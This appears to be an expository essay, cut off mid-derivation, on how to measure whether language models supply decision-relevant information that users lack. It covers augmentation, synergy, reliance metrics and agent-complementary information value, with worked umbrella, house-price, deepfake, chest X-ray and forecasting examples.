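# Can large language models supply the information that human users lack, and how should that be evaluated?

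## What does it mean for a model to supply information a person lacks?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. Developers and researchers usually judge these models by how often their answers are correct. This doesn't measure whether the people who read the answers then make better decisions. Most of the vocabulary for discussing that question comes from research on human-AI decision-making, a field older than today's chatbots.

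A sudden, severe headache can be caused by a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, describe two trial participants who acted out having such a headache and sent very similar messages asking a chatbot what to do. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. The first participant did not get the right advice, even though chatbots can evidently produce it for this case.

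The person with the headache may not know that a headache which peaks almost at once can be a sign of bleeding. The model could supply this fact in one sentence.

A person may also have the evidence but miss its relevance. Someone whose neck has been stiff since the pain began may blame the pillow. They have already made the observation and need someone to tell them what it may mean. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction in general terms, separating information a decision-maker cannot access from available information they have not worked into their judgement. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes information asymmetry from capability asymmetry. A radiologist who has talked to the patient has information that a model given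 only the scan lacks, which is an information asymmetry. Given the same scan, the model may still pick up small variations that the radiologist overlooks, which is a capability asymmetry.

The person may also not know what to ask. For example, they might ask which painkiller works best without mentioning how fast the pain came on, because they don't know that it matters. The model has to ask for that detail before it can advise well. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) treats asking about details that have not yet come up in the conversation as a separate task from clarifying an ambiguous request. Models do not seem to do even the simpler task of clarifying readily. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), they recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask what the user means, and adding retrieved documents to the prompt makes them less likely to ask,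 whether or not the question is ambiguous. The paper attributes this partly to training that rewards accurate answers and gives no credit for admitting that something is missing.

A correct answer to the question as typed supplies a missing fact, but it may not help someone who misreads their own symptoms. It could harm the person who asked about painkillers, because a competent answer about painkillers gives them no reason to go to hospital.

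### From the model's knowledge to the person's decision

A model supplies missing information only if it has the information, the information appears in the conversation, the person recognises it, and the person's decision improves. Recognising it means picking it out from the rest of what the model wrote, believing it and seeing that it applies to them. Any of these conditions can fail even when the earlier ones are met. A model that can describe a haemorrhage may not mention it when the person reports only a bad headache. It may list haemorrhage sixth among eight possible causes, and the person settles on migraine. Or the person may read and accept advice to go to hospital when they were already going, in which case the model has added nothing even though nobody made a mistake.

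A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with known answers, tests the first of these links. A typical medical exam question states the patient's age, the speed of onset and the stiff neck, then asks for the diagnosis. The question's writer has already chosen which details matter, so the model never has to ask for them. No patient reads the answer, so the score doesn't measure whether anyone would have believed it or acted on it. People using a model can do much worse than the model alone. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, models given the full written scenarios named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. A poor benchmark score is a reason to doubt that a model can help, but a good score leaves the other three links untested. Whether the model has the information and whether the person decided better because of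 it therefore need separate evidence.

### Decisions and signals

We can state the second claim exactly using decision theory. A decision problem consists of an unknown state of the world, a set of possible actions, and a payoff for each action in each state. A signal is anything that may be related to the state and that a person observes before deciding, such as a symptom, a weather forecast or a model's answer, whether right or wrong.

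Guo and colleagues use the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. They assign a loss of 100 to going without one in the rain, a loss of 50 to carrying one on a dry day, and no loss to the other two combinations, so the umbrella is worth taking once the chance of rain exceeds one in three. A forecast that raises someone's estimate from 50% to 80% doesn't change what they do, even if it is accurate and new to them, because they would have taken the umbrella anyway. A forecast that raises the estimate from 20% to 50% does change the action, and at a 50% chance of rain it cuts the expected loss from 50 to 25. The headache example has the same structure, but its payoffs are far more lopsided, so even a small probability of a bleed justifies going to hospital. Eight true sentences about tension headaches would inform the person without changing that decision.

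Complementary information is information that a person's judgement doesn't already contain and that could improve their decision. Guo and colleagues measure it as the increase in the best attainable payoff when a signal is added to the person's existing decision. This is how much an ideal reasoner would gain from the signal, and real people may gain less.

### One hundred cases

An invented example illustrates the measures that researchers apply to real people. A person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient needs emergency care, and the right answers later become known. The person first answers alone, then sees the model's answer and decides again.

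| Who is right when working alone | Cases | Assisted person is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 40 |
| Only the model | 30 | 16 |
| Only the person | 10 | 6 |
| Neither | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 62 |

Alone, the person scores 50 and the model scores 70. Someone who could always tell which of the two was right would score 80. With the model's help, the person adopts its answer in 16 of the 30 cases where only the model is right, and keeps their own answer in 6 of the 10 where only the person is right. The assisted person therefore scores 62.

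*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two measures of such a result. Augmentation is assisted performance minus the person's performance without the model (62 - 50 = +12). Synergy is assisted performance minus the better of the person alone and the model alone (62 - 70 = -8). A hospital would report a success if it compared its staff with and without the tool, but a failure if it asked whether staff should review the model's answers at all, because accepting every answer unread would have got eight more cases right.

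Real experiments show the same split. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, so augmentation was 14 points and synergy was -4. When people classified photographs of birds instead, using the same interface and an equally accurate AI, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so augmentation and synergy were both 9 points. The average over many studies is closer to the hotel review result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found augmentation of 0.53 standard deviations and synergy of -0.35. The synergy estimate comes from the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone.

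The two measures differ because they count different behaviour. Augmentation is +12 because the model's answers corrected 16 of the person's errors, while the person gave up 4 right answers for wrong ones. Synergy is -8 because the person overruled 6 model errors but turned down 14 correct model answers. When the model is the stronger of the two, synergy therefore measures what the person adds to the model, and augmentation measures what the model adds to the person. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) makes this explicit by splitting synergy into two conditions, beating the human and beating the AI, and shows that meeting both depends on each side being able to correct the other's errors.

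Whether a model supplies information that a person lacks is primarily a question of augmentation, which compares how the person does with the model to how they would have done without it. The score needed for synergy also rises as models improve, for reasons unrelated to how much people learn from them. If a better model got 95 of the 100 cases right and lifted the person from 50 to 90, augmentation would be +40 and synergy -5. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a general form of this result. In its framework, synergy is possible only if the AI becomes good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace them, and the range of abilities in which that holds narrows as their information overlaps more. In the headache case, the model could hardly replace the person anyway, because only the person can report the symptoms and decide to go.

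Relying on augmentation faces a serious objection. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that earlier studies crediting explanations with better team performance had all used an AI significantly more accurate than both the person and the team. A person can then gain simply by agreeing more often, without judging the advice. Positive augmentation is therefore evidence about the last link in the chain but little evidence about recognition, which has to be tested by looking separately at how people respond to right and wrong advice.

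Agreement with correct advice is how often the person ends up giving the model's answer when that answer is correct. In the example it is 56 of 70 cases, or 80%, but the person already had 40 of those 56 right. The model's answer was new and correct in 30 cases, and the person adopted it in 16 of them, or 53%. Recovery from wrong advice is how often the person still gives the right answer when the model's answer is wrong, here 6 of 30 cases. That figure is low partly because the person started with the right answer in only 10 of the 30 cases, and kept it in 6.

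*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found both ways of counting in use. The narrower ratios, 16 of 30 and 6 of 10, are called relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. They require a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice, which most of the reviewed studies collected. Some studies also report how often people agree with the AI, regardless of who is right. In the example that is 80 of 100, but it would be the same if the person had never changed an answer for the better and the model's answers had merely matched theirs.

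Overreliance means following a model's answer when it is wrong, and its measured rate also depends on what is counted. The rate is 24 of 30 if we count every wrong answer that the person shares with the model, but 4 of 10 if we count only the right answers that the person abandoned for the model's wrong one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a puzzle in published experiments that arises from the first count. The assisted person makes 38 errors, 24 by following wrong advice and 14 by rejecting right advice, so overreliance appears to be the main fault. Yet they would have scored higher by following the model every time, which suggests that they relied on it too little. The paper resolves this by defining reliance only over cases where the person and the model disagree. The person sided with the model in 20 of these 40 cases. If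 nothing about the individual cases helps to tell who is right, the best policy is to side with the model in all 40, since it is right in 30 of them.

By the same reasoning, reaching the 80 for a perfect choice would take hindsight. An ideal reasoner choosing between the two answers with only the evidence available at the time would score between 70 and 80, depending on how well that evidence distinguishes the model's good answers from its bad ones. A person and a model working together could also exceed 80. Hemmer and colleagues distinguish gains that come from picking the more accurate party in each case from gains that arise only through collaboration, when the joint decision is better than either individual one. In the example, gains of the second kind would have to come from the 20 cases that both get wrong.

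### Complementary team performance

Much of the literature treats synergy, under the name complementarity, as the standard that a human-AI combination ought to meet. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state the usual definition. Let L be the average error on a set of cases D, for the person, the model and the two together. Complementary team performance, CTP, is then

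CTP(D) = 1 if L_together(D) < min{L_person(D), L_model(D)}, and 0 otherwise.

In the example, the error is 0.50 for the person, 0.30 for the model and 0.38 for the two together, so CTP is 0. It would also be 0 if the assisted person had scored 51 or 70, but it would be 1 if they had scored 71.

Ferrario and colleagues think the field relies too heavily on this number. One can compute it only once the right answers are known, so the person with the headache cannot use it to decide whether to trust the reply. It is also relative, so two poor performers satisfy it if they do slightly better together. An average over all cases can hide a group of people for whom the combination does worse. And the definition ignores the size of the gain and the time and effort spent to obtain it. For this last problem, they propose subtracting the resources the interaction used, e.g. minutes of expert time, multiplied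 by a rate that the institution must set and defend. In their illustration, a forensic examiner and a voice-comparison tool already agree on most recordings, and working together to gain a little more accuracy would delay investigations and court hearings.

They propose treating complementarity as evidence of reliability. If a person and a model working under a fixed procedure have repeatedly outperformed either alone, a patient or a regulator has some reason to think that the procedure is reliable and would have been less so without one of them. Other findings, about training, monitoring or validity, can outweigh this reason. A procedure can also be reliable without complementarity. If the model is perfect, no combination can score higher, and a person who simply defers to it is following a reliable procedure. Complementarity does not guarantee reliability either, since a gain may vanish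 with the next software update or depend on a user who does not know what they are doing.

This seems the right weight to give it, but even as evidence it applies only to the procedure as a whole and doesn't show where information was lost. In the example, the person rejected 14 correct answers that the model had put on the screen, so they must have failed to recognize that those answers were right. In an open conversation, a person could end on the same 62 because the model never mentioned the right answer in those 14 cases, or because they never told it about the stiff neck, and CTP would be 0 either way.

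## How can the value of the missing information be measured?

The complementary team performance score depends on what people did with a model's answers. Researchers can also calculate the value of the answers, which is how much someone who used them perfectly would have gained. Guo and colleagues calculate this value using the decision theory from the umbrella example. A value near zero means the answers contain almost nothing useful that the person's decisions don't already reflect. If the value is large but decisions barely improve, people are failing to use what the model gives them.

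### The ideal reasoner

The calculation needs a payoff function and a joint distribution of signals and states. The payoff function S(d, ω) gives the payoff of action d in state ω. In the umbrella example, the payoff is -100 for getting wet, -50 for an unneeded umbrella and 0 otherwise. The joint distribution gives the frequency of each combination of signals and states, such as the share of days that are cloudy and have rain forecast but stay dry. A person's own decisions also count as signals.

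An imaginary ideal reasoner knows both. When a signal V takes the value v, the reasoner works out the probability of each state given v and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. The average payoff from doing this over all cases is the best attainable performance with that signal:

R(V) = E_v [ max_d E[ S(d, ω) | v ] ]

Without a signal, the reasoner has to choose the same action every time. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. Carrying an umbrella every day gives an average loss of 0.7 × 50 = 35 per day, and never carrying one gives an average loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the best payoff with no signal is R(no signal) = -30. The information value of V is the improvement on this baseline, R(V) - R(no signal). A perfect forecast would reduce the loss to 0, so no signal can be worth more than 30 here.

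This baseline suits someone who knows only how often it rains. To find out what a signal adds for a particular person, Guo and colleagues replace it with that person's own decisions, D. The agent-complementary information value, or ACIV, is

ACIV(V; D) = R(D and V) - R(D)

The "agent" can be a person, a model or the two together. Swapping V and D gives the value of what the person knows beyond the model's predictions. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes a yes-or-no test of a similar question, whether emergency physicians' decisions about whom to hospitalise contain any information about the outcome beyond what is available to a common risk score. ACIV also measures how large such a contribution is, in units of payoff.

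Nobody can list everything a person noticed and remembered, so their decisions are used to represent what they know. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that any information people use should eventually show up as variation in their behaviour. For example, someone who looks at the sky before leaving home will take an umbrella more often on cloudy days. An ideal reasoner who sees only a long record of their choices can therefore recover some information about how cloudy it was. If cloudiness still has a high ACIV on top of those choices, the person could be making better use of what they see in the sky.

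A low ACIV is more ambiguous. The signal may be unrelated to rain, or the person may already use it or an equivalent signal.

Decisions also show only roughly what someone believes. A person may carry an umbrella whether they put the chance of rain at 40% or 95%, but a forecast of sunshine might change their mind only at 40%. The ideal reasoner cannot tell these cases apart from the decision alone, so ACIV can understate what the forecast is worth to that person. ACIV can also overstate the value when the payoff rewards precise probabilities but the record contains only a yes or a no. It then counts detail that the person had in mind but never wrote down as part of the signal's value.

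### Three equally accurate models

Suppose the person takes an umbrella on 70% of rainy days and 20% of dry days. Over 1,000 days, 300 of them rainy, they carry it on 210 rainy and 140 dry days and leave it at home on 90 rainy and 560 dry days. When they take it, the chance of rain is 210/350 = 60%, and when they leave it, the chance is 90/650 = 14%. The umbrella is worth taking above one in three, so the ideal reasoner would do exactly what the person does:

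R(D) = -(140 × 50 + 90 × 100) / 1,000 = -16

Three hypothetical models each recommend an umbrella on 70% of rainy days and 20% of dry days. All three are right on 77% of days, and each has an R of -16 by itself. They differ only in which days they get wrong. The duplicate model always recommends what the person would have done. The independent model makes its errors independently of the person's, given the weather. The non-overlapping model is never wrong on the same day as the person.

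The duplicate gives the reasoner no new information, so its ACIV is 0. For the other two, the 1,000 days divide as follows.

| Person's choice | Model's recommendation | Independent: rainy / dry days | Non-overlapping: rainy / dry days | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Umbrella | 147 / 28 | 120 / 0 | Take it |
| Umbrella | No umbrella | 63 / 112 | 90 / 140 | Take it |
| No umbrella | Umbrella | 63 / 112 | 90 / 140 | Take it |
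| No umbrella | No umbrella | 27 / 448 | 0 / 420 | Leave it |

With the independent model, the reasoner carries an unneeded umbrella on 28 + 112 + 112 = 252 days and gets wet on 27:

R(D and V) = -(252 × 50 + 27 × 100) / 1,000 = -15.3, so ACIV = -15.3 + 16 = 0.7

With the non-overlapping model, the reasoner carries an unneeded umbrella on 280 days and never gets wet:

R(D and V) = -(280 × 50) / 1,000 = -14, so ACIV = -14 + 16 = 2

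All of the gain comes from days when the person would have left the umbrella at home and the model recommends taking it. With the independent model, taking it on those 175 days saves 63 × 100 = 6,300 and costs 112 × 50 = 5,600. With the non-overlapping model, it saves 9,000 and costs 7,000. A recommendation to leave the umbrella at home never changes this person's best action, so it has no value.

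The three models would score equally on an accuracy test, but they differ in how their mistakes correlate with the person's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that when the person's and the model's errors are negatively correlated, a decision-maker can find strategies that guarantee a higher expected payoff, even without knowing exactly how good the information from each is.

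A signal can also be worth more to someone who has other evidence than it is alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, which calls the same quantity marginal value, gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease only to 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If treatment is justified only above, say, 50%, it takes both flags to change the decision. Conversely, a model that accurately summarises an X-ray may add almost nothing if the doctor has already read it well. The model's benchmark scores may then rise because it has improved at what the doctor already does.

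Guo and colleagues discuss an extreme case in which the state depends on whether two coin tosses match. Knowing both tosses reveals the state, but knowing only one is worthless. Checking signals one at a time would therefore miss their value, so they suggest averaging a signal's contribution over every combination with the others, a method known as the Shapley value. This method still covers only the signals that somebody recorded.

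### What depends on the payoffs

The umbrella example assumed a loss of 100 for getting wet. The next table changes only that number.

| Loss from getting wet | Umbrella worth taking above | ACIV, independent | ACIV, non-overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 40% | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 33% | 0.7 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0 | 21 |

At a loss of 1,000, the independent model becomes worthless. Even when it and the person both predict dry weather, the chance of rain is 27/475, or almost 6%, so the ideal reasoner takes the umbrella every day. The non-overlapping model becomes very valuable, because on the 420 days when it and the person both predict dry weather, they are certainly right. At a loss of 75, the independent model is more valuable than the non-overlapping one. When the person and the non-overlapping model disagree, the chance of rain is 39%, which is so close to the new threshold that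 taking the umbrella and leaving it are almost equally good.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, found a similar dependence in real medical data, but with humans supplying information to a model. They studied what five radiologists could add to a model that reads chest X-rays, using 500 images and five conditions. For each of the 25 pairings of a radiologist with a condition, they measured how much the radiologist's reading improved the predicted probabilities. They compared this with boundary regret, the payoff lost by sticking to the model's preferred action after seeing the reading. They prove that average boundary regret equals the value of consulting the radiologist.

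When both kinds of error were treated as equally bad, the two measures tended to agree, with an average correlation of 0.48. When a false alarm was treated as five times as bad as a missed condition, the radiologists knew just as much, but acting on a finding now required a probability above 5/6, which the model rarely gave. In 18 of the 25 pairings, the radiologist's reading then never changed the best action. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and model differed most, 97% had no estimated decision value.

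These results make it hard to describe a model's complementary value without naming a decision. Sometimes the decision is clear but the payoffs are not. For example, doctors may worry more about a missed diagnosis in a younger patient than in an older one. Guo and colleagues therefore also compare signals across many payoff functions.

Their check uses proper scoring rules, which score probability forecasts so that a forecaster does best by reporting their true belief. With two possible states, one can build any decision problem from simple scoring rules that each have a single threshold, like the one in three for the umbrella, so the check computes ACIV at thresholds from 0 to 1. If one signal has the higher value at every threshold, it is at least as useful for every decision, which economists call being more informative in Blackwell's sense. Guo and colleagues compared five models for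 detecting heart problems on chest X-rays and found that one, a Vision Transformer, beat the other four at every threshold. Neither of the two weather models beats the other at every threshold, so the better choice depends on how much the person minds getting wet.

### Estimating the value from records

Nobody knows the true joint distribution, so Guo and colleagues estimate ACIV from past cases. Each record must include the signal, the person's decision and the outcome. They fit two statistical predictors of the outcome's probability, one using the decision and the signal and the other using the decision alone. For each case, they find the best action given each predictor's probability, then use the actual outcome to calculate what that action would have earned. The estimated ACIV is the average difference between the two payoffs.

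The two predictors lead to different actions only on days when the person left the umbrella at home and the independent model recommended taking it. On those days, the predictor that uses only the person's decision gives a 14% chance of rain, so its best action is to leave the umbrella. The predictor that also uses the recommendation gives 36%, so its best action is to take it. The second predictor's payoff is therefore 100 higher if it rains and 50 lower if it stays dry. The average difference over 1,000 days is 0.7, as before.

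Researchers should test the predictors on cases not used to fit them, since otherwise the one with more inputs could score better by memorising noise. The predictors should also be well calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 36% of the days when they predict a 36% chance of rain. Guo and colleagues prove that the smaller the calibration error, the less the estimate can fall short of the best value obtainable from a given predictor.

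Small errors matter most near a threshold. In the example, the threshold is 33%, and the 36% is estimated from 175 days of records. Even with 1,000 days, chance would put the estimate below the threshold roughly a quarter of the time, and the model would appear to have no value. The choice of predictor also affects the estimated value. Guo and colleagues estimated the information value of the same chest X-rays with three standard methods and got 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108.

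Prediction errors can also make information seem valuable when it isn't. Shah and colleagues simulated decisions in which a human signal improved the predictions but could never change the best action. With accurate probability estimates, their method correctly reported no decision value. When they distorted the estimates that included the human signal, by about as much as mistaking a 50% chance for 73%, the method reported value in 23% to 40% of cases. A positive ACIV estimate is therefore weak evidence of decision value unless it stays positive with a different predictor and the predicted probabilities are shown to be well calibrated.

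### The value of a single answer

ACIV is an average over all cases, so it doesn't show which answers are worth reading. The instance-level version, ILIV, measures how much the ideal reasoner gains from knowing the signal, using only the cases in which the signal had a particular value.

The independent weather model recommends an umbrella on 350 of the 1,000 days. A reasoner who knows only the person's decisions loses an average of 22 on those days, and one who also knows the recommendation loses 20, so the recommendation has an ILIV of 2. A recommendation to leave the umbrella has an ILIV of 0. The ACIV is the average of these two values weighted by how often each recommendation occurs, which is 0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 0 = 0.7.

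ILIV can also measure the effect of being told something false, e.g. that the recommendation was to leave the umbrella when it was really to take it. Guo and colleagues use this to build a new kind of explanation. A common existing method, SHAP, divides a model's prediction among its inputs. It reveals the inputs in every possible order and averages how far each one moves the prediction. Their method, ILIV-SHAP, does the same but tracks how much each input raises the ILIV of the prediction:

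credit for an input = average over orders of [ILIV with the input revealed - ILIV without it]

Suppose a model estimates house prices and lowers its estimate by $17,500 because a house dates from 1940. SHAP would show this as a large effect. If people already lower their own estimates for old houses by about the right amount, ILIV-SHAP would give the house's age little credit and give more to an input that people ignore or cannot interpret. This calculation requires knowing what people decide without help, so Guo and colleagues first collected unaided guesses from a separate group.

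### The house-price experiment

Guo and colleagues tested whether these quantities predict what real people do. In a preregistered online experiment, 421 participants in the United States each guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa. They then saw a model's estimate for each house and could revise their guess.

Participants saw six facts about each house, such as its living area and year of construction. The researchers labelled two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and altered their scales, so that people could make little sense of them. One model used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs until the two models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. The ACIV, measured as a reduction in percentage error,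 was 4.61 points for the six-fact model and 2.00 points for the four-fact model.

One group of participants saw only the model's estimate, a second also saw a SHAP explanation, and a third saw a SHAP explanation that highlighted the inputs ILIV-SHAP had identified as adding to human judgement. The table shows how many percentage points participants' average percentage error fell between their first and second guesses.

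| Model | Estimate only | SHAP | SHAP and ILIV-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ACIV (six facts) | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Low ACIV (four facts) | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the high-ACIV model, highlighting helped by about one point compared with either alternative. The statistical tests appear to treat each participant's 12 answers as independent observations, which probably makes the difference look more certain than it is.

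The evidence that ACIV identifies the better assistant is weaker. Averaged over the three conditions, people improved by 6.24 points with the high-ACIV model and 5.96 with the low-ACIV one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.555). Without the highlighting, they improved slightly more with the low-ACIV model. Participants who saw only an estimate had a single number and no way of knowing which part of it came from facts they couldn't read, so it seems that they could not pick out the extra information.

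Highlighting was also associated with smaller gains for the low-ACIV model, so whether it helps depends on what it highlights. Guo and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept because they built the complementarity into the task by hiding the meaning of two facts. The models were also price predictors with six inputs or fewer, not language models.

People improved by up to 6.94 points with a model whose ACIV was only 4.61, even though ACIV assumes ideal use. The two numbers come from different calculations, but improvement can also exceed ACIV because of the baseline ACIV uses. R(D and V) is the upper limit on performance with the person's judgement and the signal. ACIV compares this with R(D), the best possible use of the person's decisions, rather than with the person's actual performance. If someone always guesses 20% too high, the ideal reasoner has already corrected for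 this in R(D), so a model that lowers the guesses helps the person without adding to ACIV.

A high augmentation score is not enough to show that a model supplied missing information. In the weather example with a loss of 1,000 for getting wet, the person who carries on as before loses 97 per day on average because they leave the umbrella at home far too often. If they took it whenever either they or the independent model favoured it, they would lose 39.6. Augmentation would be 57.4, even though the ACIV is 0. Using the model would reduce the losses from this bad habit, but the simple rule of always carrying an umbrella would reduce them further.

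People can also gain much less than the ACIV. Guo and colleagues reanalysed 34,783 predictions from an earlier experiment in which people gave their confidence before and after seeing a model's. On four tasks, people's squared error fell by between 12% and 37% of the ACIV. The paper concludes that ACIV predicts how much people improve, but there were only four tasks, and ranking them by ACIV does not give the same order as ranking them by improvement. The ACIV was higher for the census task than for the cities task (0.115 against 0.092), yet people improved less than half as much on the census task.

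For squared error and similar losses, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* expresses the gain over the best use of the person's own information as the marginal value of the model's signal minus a penalty for misusing it. If the penalty exceeds the value, the person does worse than they could have done alone. The two terms are linked, since a more valuable signal may also be easier to misuse.

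### Deepfakes and chest X-rays

The same method can identify information that people had but did not use. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or AI-generated deepfakes. Participants estimated the probability that a video was fake, saw a computer vision model's prediction and could then change their answer. The reanalysis also included seven features that earlier researchers had labelled by hand, such as blurriness or a flickering face.

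All the data together defined the total possible information value. The model's predictions alone carried about 65% of that total. People's first answers carried about 15%, and their answers after seeing the model's prediction carried about 30%, less than half the value of the predictions alone.

One feature, a flickering face, had a high ACIV over people's first answers and a much lower one over the model's predictions, so the model was already using this clue and people mostly were not. After people saw the predictions, the features' ACIV over their answers barely changed, apart from a slight drop for flickering. Guo and colleagues take this as support for the idea that people simply rely on the prediction without processing the information in it. This cannot be the full explanation, because people who copied the model every time would have reached 65%. Participants seem to have moved part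 of the way towards the prediction without learning when to give it more weight.

ACIV doesn't distinguish information that a person lacks from information they overlook. It is high both for the flickering, which every participant could see, and for Feature Y in the house-price experiment, which nobody could interpret. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to know what the person could see. The distinction affects the remedy, since someone who overlooks a flicker may only need to be told where to look.

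A second demonstration used chest X-rays and radiologists' written reports, with blood tests as the evidence of heart problems. Each of five vision models added at least 20% of the total available information value to what the reports provided, and the reports added something to every model. But some of the value credited to the models may be information that was already in the reports, which would weaken the evidence that radiologists and models should work together. The researchers had used a simple program to reduce each report to labels that marked findings as positive, negative or uncertain, so a slightly enlarged heart and a massively enlarged one might have received the same label.

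### Forecasts from language models

Language models are easiest to assess this way when they give a probability. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) asked four models from the gpt-oss and Llama families to forecast 4,974 events, such as whether a central bank would cut interest rates. Each event already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical method. The models could not search for news and did not see the existing forecast.

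The mathematics is simple if the payoff is squared error and the forecasts can only be mixed in fixed proportions. Let g be the existing forecast, f the model's forecast and y the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The largest possible reduction in average squared error is then

(E[(f - g)(g - y)])² / E[(f - g)²]

The numerator is large when the model's disagreements with the existing forecast correlate with that forecast's errors. If the model tends to be lower when the market is too high, mixing in some of the model's forecast improves on the market's. If the disagreements are uncorrelated with the errors, the reduction is zero, however often the model and the market disagree. The formula does not include the model's accuracy.

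The best single model's error was about 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts after a standard statistical correction. Mixing the four models' forecasts with the existing ones still reduced the error by 3.35%. On 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar in size but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for a much more elaborate system that searches the news. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the system did slightly worse than the market price, but the two combined did better than the price alone.

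The gain also depended on who had made the existing forecast. Tiwari and colleagues found almost no gain for Polymarket, a large prediction market, but a clear gain for INFER, a crowd forecasting platform. Within markets and crowds, the models' forecasts deserved less weight when more people had taken part. Larger groups may already have gathered most of the information in the models' forecasts, although the comparison cannot prove this.

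In another test, the researchers showed the models the existing forecast before asking for their own. The value of combining the two forecasts fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. To measure what a model can add to someone's judgement, a study should therefore also collect the model's answer without telling it what the person thinks. In everyday use, people often include their own guess when they ask a question, so the answer may contain less that is new to them.

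Tiwari and colleagues themselves point out that smaller forecast errors do not prove that decisions are better. As in the umbrella example, a more accurate probability may not change what a person does.

### Answers in ordinary language

Most chatbot answers are text rather than probabilities. The two predictors learn from repeated patterns, and hardly any two paragraphs are the same. In principle they could take text as input, but somebody usually has to reduce it to a few variables first, as with the radiology reports. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a language model for this step, before training another one to pick out complementary information. They ask it to list the findings mentioned in a set of reports and keep those that come up often enough to support an estimate. They then ask it seven times whether each finding is present in each report and take the majority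 answer. The result is a row of yes-or-no signals for each report, and one can estimate the ACIV of these signals. This procedure excludes rare findings, even though one of them may be what a reader needed to know.

ACIV is harder to interpret for conversations than for written reports, because the signal in a conversation depends partly on the person who receives it. The vision model's prediction for a given video was the same whoever watched it, but the two people with the sudden headache got opposite advice after sending nearly the same message. An ACIV estimated from conversations therefore reflects both the model and the way its users ask, and a low value could mean either that the model had nothing to add or that the right question never came up. The estimate is also an average over users. A warning about sudden headaches may be new to one user and obvious to a nurse, and an estimate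 that averages over both won't match the warning's value to either.

Finally, the method requires researchers to know what happened. They can check whether it rained, what a house sold for or what a blood test showed. But patients whom a doctor sends home without a test may never find out what they had, and they probably differ from those who were tested. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to accept a job will not learn how the other choice would have turned out, so there is no outcome to fit either predictor to.

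## Do models know what people do not, or make the same mistakes?

An ideal reasoner knows how often a model is right and on what kinds of questions. People who consult a chatbot rarely know this, especially if the model is new or their question is unlike any they have asked before.

In the umbrella example, the independent model catches 70% of rainy days, and someone who takes the umbrella whenever either their own judgement or the model's output favours it gains 0.7 per day. If the model caught only 60%, they would lose 0.2 per day, because too many of the extra umbrellas would be unnecessary. The ideal reasoner would follow the model at 70% and ignore it at 60%. A person who knows only that the model catches between 60% and 70% of rainy days can't be sure that following it will help, whereas ignoring it leaves them no worse off than before.

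### A guarantee for cautious users

Byun and Wilder ask when someone in this position can use a model and still be certain of doing better than they would alone. They treat the person's view and the model's answer as two noisy measurements of one unknown quantity θ, such as how far a campaign message shifts voters' opinions:

H = aθ + e_H

M = cθ + e_M

H is the person's signal, M is the model's signal, and a and c are constants. The errors e_H and e_M average zero but may be correlated. The person wants to minimize the average squared error of their estimate. H is scaled so that it is the person's best estimate without the model.

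The person knows how reliable their own signal is and how closely M follows H. They don't know how closely M follows the truth, only that the covariance of M and θ (how far the two rise and fall together) is at least some minimum δ. Many real situations are like this. For example, a scientist can quickly collect a model's predictions for a hundred possible experiments and compare them with their own, but has to run the experiments to find out which predictions are right.

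Suppose the person adds a fraction w of the model's signal to their own, which gives the estimate H + wM. Compared with using H alone, the average squared error changes by

w² Var(M) - 2w Cov(θ - H, M)

The first term is the cost of bringing in another variable signal. The second is the benefit, and it depends on θ - H, which is the person's own error. Adding some of M therefore helps only if M tends to be high when the person's estimate is too low. This covariance has two parts:

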